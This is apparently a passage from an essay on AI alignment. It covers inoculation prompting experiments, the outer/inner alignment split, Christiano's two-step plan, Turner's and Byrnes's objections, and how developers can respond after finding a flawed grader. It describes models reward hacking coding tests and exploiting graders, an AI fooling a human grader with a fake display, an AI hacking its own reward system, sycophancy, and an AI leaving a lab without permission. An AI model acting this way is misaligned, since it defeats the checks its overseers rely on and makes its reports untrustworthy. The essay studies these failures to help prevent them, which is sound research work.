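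Wichers and colleagues describe their method in nearly these terms, as changing the instructions to match the feedback instead of changing the feedback to match the task. The objection is right that the experiments don't hold fixed whether the rewarded answers are what the prompt requested, though they do hold fixed which answers earn reward.

But the repair is incomplete, because nobody will use the assistant with x′. The developers want correct programs under x, which never appears in the inoculated training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes inoculation as cutting the connection between the flawed rewards and behavior in deployment. The assistant's behavior under x then depends on how it generalizes from x′, which is the inner side of the problem. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment under innocent prompts, which is a failure of that generalization.

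The objection also doesn't fit some of the experiments well. Training on examples that express a taste for out-of-tune recorder solos causes misalignment, and a prompt calling the assistant malicious and evil reduced it, even though that prompt doesn't request such a taste. The restaurant reviews had true scores from the start, so the prompt had no wrong feedback to correct.

Inoculation is therefore an outer repair if the prompt is part of the specification, and an inner repair otherwise. Wentworth and Hubinger's dispute similarly depended on whether the training situations are part of the specification. The causal finding holds either way, and developers who can't fix a grader can sometimes change what a model learns from it.

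### How feedback and generalization interact

Being able to change one factor at a time doesn't mean that each contributes a fixed amount. Let m be the rate of misbehavior after training. The interaction between feedback and prompt is

(m_flawed, ordinary − m_flawed, inoculated) − (m_correct, ordinary − m_correct, inoculated)

The first bracket is how much inoculation helps when the feedback is flawed, and the second is how much it helps when the feedback is correct. If the effects of the two factors were additive, the result would be zero. Wichers and colleagues tried inoculation on data that showed none of the unwanted behavior and found no significant loss of task performance. Such data leaves little misbehavior to prevent, so the second bracket should be close to zero, while the first was often large. The prompt therefore matters mostly because the feedback is flawed, and the flaw does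 less damage with the right prompt.

The perfect-labels experiment covered all four combinations of honest or hacking answers with the instruction kept or removed. Hacking fell only when the answers were honest and the instruction was kept. It rose in the other three combinations, and rose most with hacking answers and the instruction removed. The effect of the labels therefore depended on the prompt. It also depended on how much the model hacked to begin with.

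These experiments support a partial causal separation between outer and inner misalignment in the models tested. The models range from one with 2 billion parameters to Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, well behind current systems, and most learned by imitation in a single narrow setting. Anthropic's study is closer to real practice because it used the company's own training environments, but the one attempt to repeat its inoculation result in Olmo-7B showed no benefit.

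Inoculation prompting may work differently in frontier training, which lasts much longer and combines many graders, whose flaws may call for different prompts. Deployed agents also read long and varied instructions, some of which may happen to resemble an inoculation prompt. Developers have to know about an unwanted behavior before they can write a prompt that asks for it, so the method helps least with flaws that a capable model finds and its developers have missed.

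## Should alignment work be divided into two problems?

Even if investigators can't always label a failure "outer" or "inner", researchers might still do well to divide their work that way. Paul Christiano described the usual division as a two-step plan in an AXRP interview (2021). Developers first find an objective that captures what humans want well enough for the purpose, then build a system that has internalized this objective, or at least doesn't pursue anything else. The makers of the coding assistant would first need a way to grade programs that reflects what the company needs, and then an assistant that has adopted that standard as its own.

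Christiano admitted that the plan uses "objective" loosely. In the first step, the objective ranks systems by how well they behave, and in the second, the system applies something similar to its own actions. He also doubted that a final solution would have one piece for each step. He thought of outer alignment mainly as a warm-up, because researchers can work on it before they know how to solve the rest.

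### When both steps would be enough

Let U(a) be how good a plan a is by the designers' standards, R(a) the reward it would earn, and V(a) the value the system places on it, all on the same scale. Then

|V(a) − U(a)| ≤ |V(a) − R(a)| + |R(a) − U(a)|

The first term on the right is the inner gap and the second is the outer gap. If neither exceeds 1 point for any plan the system might consider, the value it assigns to a plan is never more than 2 points off. The plan it rates highest is then at most 4 points worse than the best one available, since it might overrate the former by 2 and underrate the latter by 2. Success at both steps would therefore be enough to keep the system's choice close to the best plan.

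The first step is easier than it sounds because it is limited to "any plan the system might consider." In a reply to an essay on the confusion between the two terms, one researcher defined outer alignment relative to a particular AI. Under that definition, the reward has to lead to good outcomes only when that AI maximizes it as well as it can. Suppose the grader gives 10 points for a correct program, 8 for one that fails on an empty list, and 15 for one that rewrites the tests. An assistant that can't find a way to rewrite the tests scores highest by writing correct programs, so the grader is good enough for that assistant. It would not be good enough for a later model, which might find a way to rewrite them.

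Under this definition, developers can also use an AI to help oversee itself. If they could get the assistant to tell the graders everything it knows about the customer records, the graders would know enough to judge this assistant, even if another assistant might know more.

Christiano later made a similar concession in comments on a draft of Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. He said the reward doesn't have to measure exactly what humans want. It could correlate with what they want in the situations the AI can reach, as long as the AI can't predict where the two differ. By this standard, a grader who sometimes misclicks is acceptable, but one who never tests code on an empty list is not, because the AI could predict that mistake.

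A good reward would nearly be enough by itself if no single decision could do much harm, because developers could keep retraining the system while it works. If the assistant makes at most 200 bad changes of a new kind before retraining corrects it, and each costs the company at most $50, the total loss is at most $10,000, which the company could accept.

The bound doesn't protect against failures where a single decision is catastrophic. Christiano imagined a system that behaves well except that, once in every quadrillion decisions, it decides to start killing all the humans. A test of a billion decisions would have about a one-in-a-million chance of catching this. If copies of the system together made a trillion decisions a day, it would happen about once every 1,000 days. Good average performance in training doesn't rule this out, even if conditions in deployment exactly match those in training.

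For this reason, Christiano preferred to divide the work by stakes. Some researchers could assume that every decision is low-stakes and focus on the reward. Others could assume that they can recognize a catastrophe and try to build a system that never causes one. He liked the low-stakes assumption because it is about the environment, not the algorithm. Researchers who assume that a system will internalize whatever objective they choose may end up with a plan that depends almost entirely on that assumption. Still, he didn't expect the techniques that solve alignment to divide neatly by stakes either.

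### Turner's case against the plan

Turner used Christiano's description to criticize a strict version of the plan, though he didn't claim that Christiano favored it. In this version, developers write an objective that a very capable system could safely maximize, train the system on it, and make the system care about nothing else. Turner thinks each part is either unnecessary or much harder than it needs to be.

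Turner calls the first part "robust grading". Researchers have failed to find objectives that would be safe to maximize, even for simple goals such as making diamonds or copying a single strawberry. If the difficulty lay in the complexity of human values, copying a strawberry should have been much easier. Turner infers that robust grading is very difficult whatever the goal, and may be harder than alignment itself.

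He argues that the problem has no solution if the grading procedure is a physical process, because an AI with enough control over the world can always increase the score by changing the machinery that produces it. Penalties for tampering don't help if the AI cares about its total score over a long period. Suppose honest work earns 1 point per step for 10,000 steps, or 10,000 points. An AI that tampers might lose 100 points on each of the first ten steps, then set its score to 10 points for each of the remaining 9,990. It would end up with 98,900 points.

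Turner's second objection is that a reward doesn't have to express the goal. He compares it to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A reader of his *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* (2023) asked how a reward could shape what a system learns without having to signal what is good. Turner answered with the example of teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws slightly. The trainer doesn't value slightly raised paws, but the treat helps the dog learn to stand. A reward can mark what the trainer values, and this often works, but its effect on learning doesn't depend on that.

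His third objection is that the plan aims for the wrong kind of motivation. An AI that cares only about how many diamonds a smart person would expect its plan to produce will mislead that person if doing so raises the estimate. The developers then have to defend the grader against an AI that they deliberately made to look for the grader's weaknesses. Turner would rather train the AI to care about diamonds directly.

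Turner also doesn't think the AI has to care about only one thing. Someone who wants both apples and bananas can buy them on the same trip, and an AI with several values might similarly choose plans that serve them all. He thinks people could survive alongside an AI with some strange values if it also cared about people strongly enough. But he adds that a weak value might not last, since the AI's other values could lead it to remove the weak one.

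Turner points to humans as evidence. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to activate his brain's reward circuits, although past rewards helped form the values he acts on. In the plan's terms, human values are an inner alignment failure, but they are also our only example of values compatible with ours. Turner guesses that this is about one bit of evidence against the plan, which would halve its odds. That weight seems sensible, since brains and neural networks learn in quite different ways.

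### How much of the plan survives

These objections are strongest against the strict version. Christiano already concedes that the reward need not be exact, and an objective that only has to withstand one particular AI doesn't need to be safe for every possible AI to maximize. The argument about physical scores still applies if the AI can tamper successfully, but a language model that only writes short programs in an isolated container may be unable to.

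Hubinger, who helped introduce the two terms, gave Turner a looser account of the plan. If the reward describes getting gold coins, the aim is a model that cares about gold coins. Suppose a person watches an AI through one-way glass and presses a button when it seems to have reached a coin. The AI could fool this person by putting a convincing video display behind the glass. An AI that cared about gold coins would have no reason to do this, so the person grading it wouldn't have to be impossible to fool.

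Turner had few complaints about this version. In a dialogue that Hubinger accepted as a reasonable picture of his views, the character representing him replies that developers would still need to worry in practice about the grader being fooled. The character adds that they would need more reward data to rule out an AI that also likes silver coins, and perhaps to discourage deception during training.

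A commenter on the essay developed the same worry. Some inputs that would fool a grader are so peculiar that an AI would meet them only if someone searched for them, but others arise naturally from the task. An AI learning to collect diamonds may well come across cubic zirconia, or a place the grader's camera can't see. If the grader gets these wrong, training strengthens the wrong values, however the developers think of reward. Turner asked which situations needed correct grades, and doubted that a robust reward function was the natural solution.

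The experiments with language models support the commenter on this point. Models trained on programming tasks found weaknesses in their graders without anyone telling them to look, and reward then made the exploits more common. If a grader makes the same mistake every time, training will reinforce the wrong behavior. Turner's advice to stop looking for an objective that is extremely hard to exploit therefore goes too far for the tasks a model trains on. His claim that nobody has to grade every plan a superintelligence could think of is more defensible.

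He does accept a modest form of outer alignment. Other things being equal, he thinks it is better to reward an AI for doing good things and penalize it for bad ones. He also thinks the simple picture of training as maximizing reward works well for chess, where a program can check who won. Shah compares that picture to Newtonian mechanics and the chisel picture to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to use.

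Another reader agreed that rewards don't directly determine an AI's goals, but thought this made alignment harder because it gives developers less control over the result. This is probably the best reply to Turner. The two-step plan at least states what would count as success, whereas Turner doesn't say which rewards would produce which values. He admits that developers control rewards far better than what an AI learns to value, and he regards the link between rewards and learned values as the main unsolved problem.

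Turner wrote that he would become more pessimistic about his approach if it hadn't led to new, experimentally confirmed insights within about a year. He worked on the experiment in which training on honest answers led a model to cheat, which is a result of this kind, although it came in 2025, after his deadline. Someone who checked only whether the answers were labeled correctly would not have predicted it.

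### An improvement that makes the system worse

Solving both outer and inner alignment would be enough, but partial progress on either one doesn't necessarily help. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn somewhat like brains do, gives an example in which progress on inner alignment does harm.

The AI in his example has a fixed system that computes its reward and a learned value function that estimates how much reward a plan will bring. It chooses plans that its value function rates highly. In this design, inner alignment means the value function agrees with the reward.

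Now suppose the AI generates a plan to secretly hack its own reward system and set the reward as high as it will go. The designers don't want this, but the plan would produce a huge reward. If the value function rates the plan poorly, it underestimates the reward, so the AI is inner misaligned. If training corrects this error, the AI becomes better inner aligned and more likely to carry out the plan.

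With invented numbers, the designers' value for the plan is −100 and the reward it would bring is 1,000.

| | Value the AI places on hacking | Gap from the reward | Gap from the designers' value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | −5 | 1,005 | 95 |
| After the update | 600 | 400 | 700 |

If the AI values its ordinary work at 10, it prefers that work before the update and hacking afterwards. The inner gap has shrunk by more than half, but the total error, which is what matters to the designers, has grown from 95 to 700. The inequality still holds because the outer gap for this plan is 1,100, which leaves room for a very large total error. Reducing one term on the right-hand side lowers the limit on the total error, but the error itself can still grow.

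Byrnes recommends judging each update by whether it brings the AI's values closer to what the designers intended. By that standard the update is bad, whatever it does for inner alignment. He still considers the outer/inner distinction an excellent starting point, but he doesn't expect the two problems to have separate solutions. He is more hopeful about methods that address both, such as interpretability, the study of what is going on inside a network. If developers could see the AI considering the hack, they could use that information both to set the reward and to check what the AI had learned.

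His example assumes an AI with a separate value function that evaluates plans it has never tried. Most current language models don't choose their words this way, so the example doesn't show that ordinary training will lead them to hack their rewards. But improving inner alignment could make an AI worse at its intended task even without hacking. If the boat in CoastRunners had learned to race, more training to make it care about targets would have improved its inner alignment and ruined it as a racer.

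Efforts to make a system more robust can also backfire. Turner imagines an AI that cares about people and works in a closed laboratory. Its developers search for situations where it would leave without permission, and find one where it believes that someone outside is dying and that asking first would take too long. They penalize it for leaving. The penalty may teach it to ask permission, but it may also weaken its concern for the dying person. Turner presents this as a risk of such training, not as a reason never to do it.

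It is more practical to test any improvement in one part against what the designers want from the whole system than to finish the outer problem first, even if finishing it first seems safer. In the discussion of *Formal Inner Alignment Prospectus*, one commenter argued that a complete answer to "what do we want?" would leave only one inner problem, in which parts of the system manipulate an imperfect search. But if nobody can give a complete answer, researchers who wait for one will never start on the inner problem.

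### Other ways to divide the work

Shah's quiz showed how inconsistently researchers apply the labels "outer" and "inner" misalignment. He thinks the labels are more useful for structuring a plan, though he would still avoid the words. In his plan, developers decide what counts as good feedback, build a process that provides it, and then look for new situations in which the AI would behave badly and fix that behavior.

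This resembles the two-step plan but assigns some of the work to a different step. If good feedback must reward the right action only when the AI has the right reasons, then providing feedback includes looking inside the network for signs of deception, which researchers would traditionally have called inner alignment. Shah prefers to talk about the quality of the feedback, the distribution of the data, and what the model knows that its overseers don't. Two teams can agree, for example, that the graders couldn't see the customer data without first agreeing on whether the problem is outer misalignment.

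The researcher who defined outer alignment relative to a particular AI also separated two uses of "outer" and "inner" that people often confuse. In the first use, the terms name types of threat. Outer misalignment covers catastrophes that result from bad reward signals, including cases where an AI generalizes badly from those signals, while inner misalignment covers catastrophes that would happen whether or not the rewards were bad. In the second use, outer and inner alignment are parts of a plan, two conditions that would together be sufficient for safety.

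Developers can address the threat of inner misalignment without achieving inner alignment. For example, a company might restrict what its coding assistant can access and have another model check everything it does, so that the assistant can't cause a disaster even if it tries to. Researchers call this approach AI control. So even if a threat is real, it doesn't follow that we must solve the problem the way the two-step plan describes.

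Researchers can also divide the alignment problem into more than two parts. *Giving AIs safe motivations* uses four steps, and its author now finds it easier to see how solving all four would solve the whole problem. Any such division needs an argument that solving the parts would solve the whole. For the two-step approach, the inequality provides that argument only if both gaps are small for every plan the AI might consider.

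### After a developer finds a flawed reward

Suppose the coding assistant's developers discover late in training that the tests never use an empty list, and that the assistant has been exploiting this. They can correct the tests and continue training, retrain from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), or keep the tests as they are and change the training prompts.

The two-step plan recommends correcting the tests first, and Byrnes's example supports this. It makes little sense to train the assistant to pursue a reward its developers already know is wrong. Shah's questions make the advice more specific, because more tests won't help much if the people writing them still can't see the customer data.

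In terms of Turner's chisel metaphor, new tests must also undo what the old ones have already carved into the assistant. Under replicator dynamics, if the exploit took 345 time units to spread, a disadvantage equal to its earlier advantage would take roughly another 345 to reverse that spread, and one ten times as large would take about 35. But the new tests act directly only on behavior they grade. If the assistant has also become more willing to deceive employees, and no training task involves an employee, the tests don't penalize that tendency. It may persist unless unlearning the exploit also weakens it.

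Returning to an earlier checkpoint avoids this uncertainty if the checkpoint is from before the exploit began. Suppose developers notice the problem at the end of week nine and find from their records that the assistant started exploiting empty lists at the beginning of week four. Returning to the end of week three would discard six weeks of training. Returning only to week seven, when the exploit first became common enough to worry them, would discard less but might keep most of what they want to remove. Jose and Stastny found that misalignment rose at about the time their models began to hack, which is a reason to choose the earlier checkpoint.

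Changing the prompts makes the most sense when developers know what the exploit is but can't build a grader that catches it. The table summarizes the choice.

| Response | When it fits | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the tests and continue | Developers found the flaw early, and the exploit is narrow | The assistant keeps habits that no test grades, or aims to pass the new tests |
| Correct the tests and retrain from a checkpoint | The exploit has spread, or the model behaves worse elsewhere | Developers choose too late a checkpoint, or reuse data from the flawed model |
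| Keep the tests and permit the exploit in training prompts | Developers know the exploit but can't grade it reliably | Similar prompts bring the exploit back in use |

Developers can combine these responses by returning to a checkpoint, correcting the flaws they can fix, and using permissive prompts for the rest. How much effort they should put in depends partly on the stakes, as Christiano's division suggests. An assistant that writes small programs for people to review can stay in use while developers retrain it, but one that can delete a company's records should lose that access before retraining, whether its misalignment turns out to be outer or inner.

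Developers have tried all three kinds of response. OpenAI went back to an earlier model after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and it removed a flawed reward after finding the goblins. Anthropic tested permissive prompts in its 2025 study.

The goblins also turned up in the data for a later model, so going back to a checkpoint may not be enough. If developers retrain the coding assistant from its week-three checkpoint using programs that the flawed version wrote in week eight, they may teach it the exploit again by imitation, even if the tests are now perfect.
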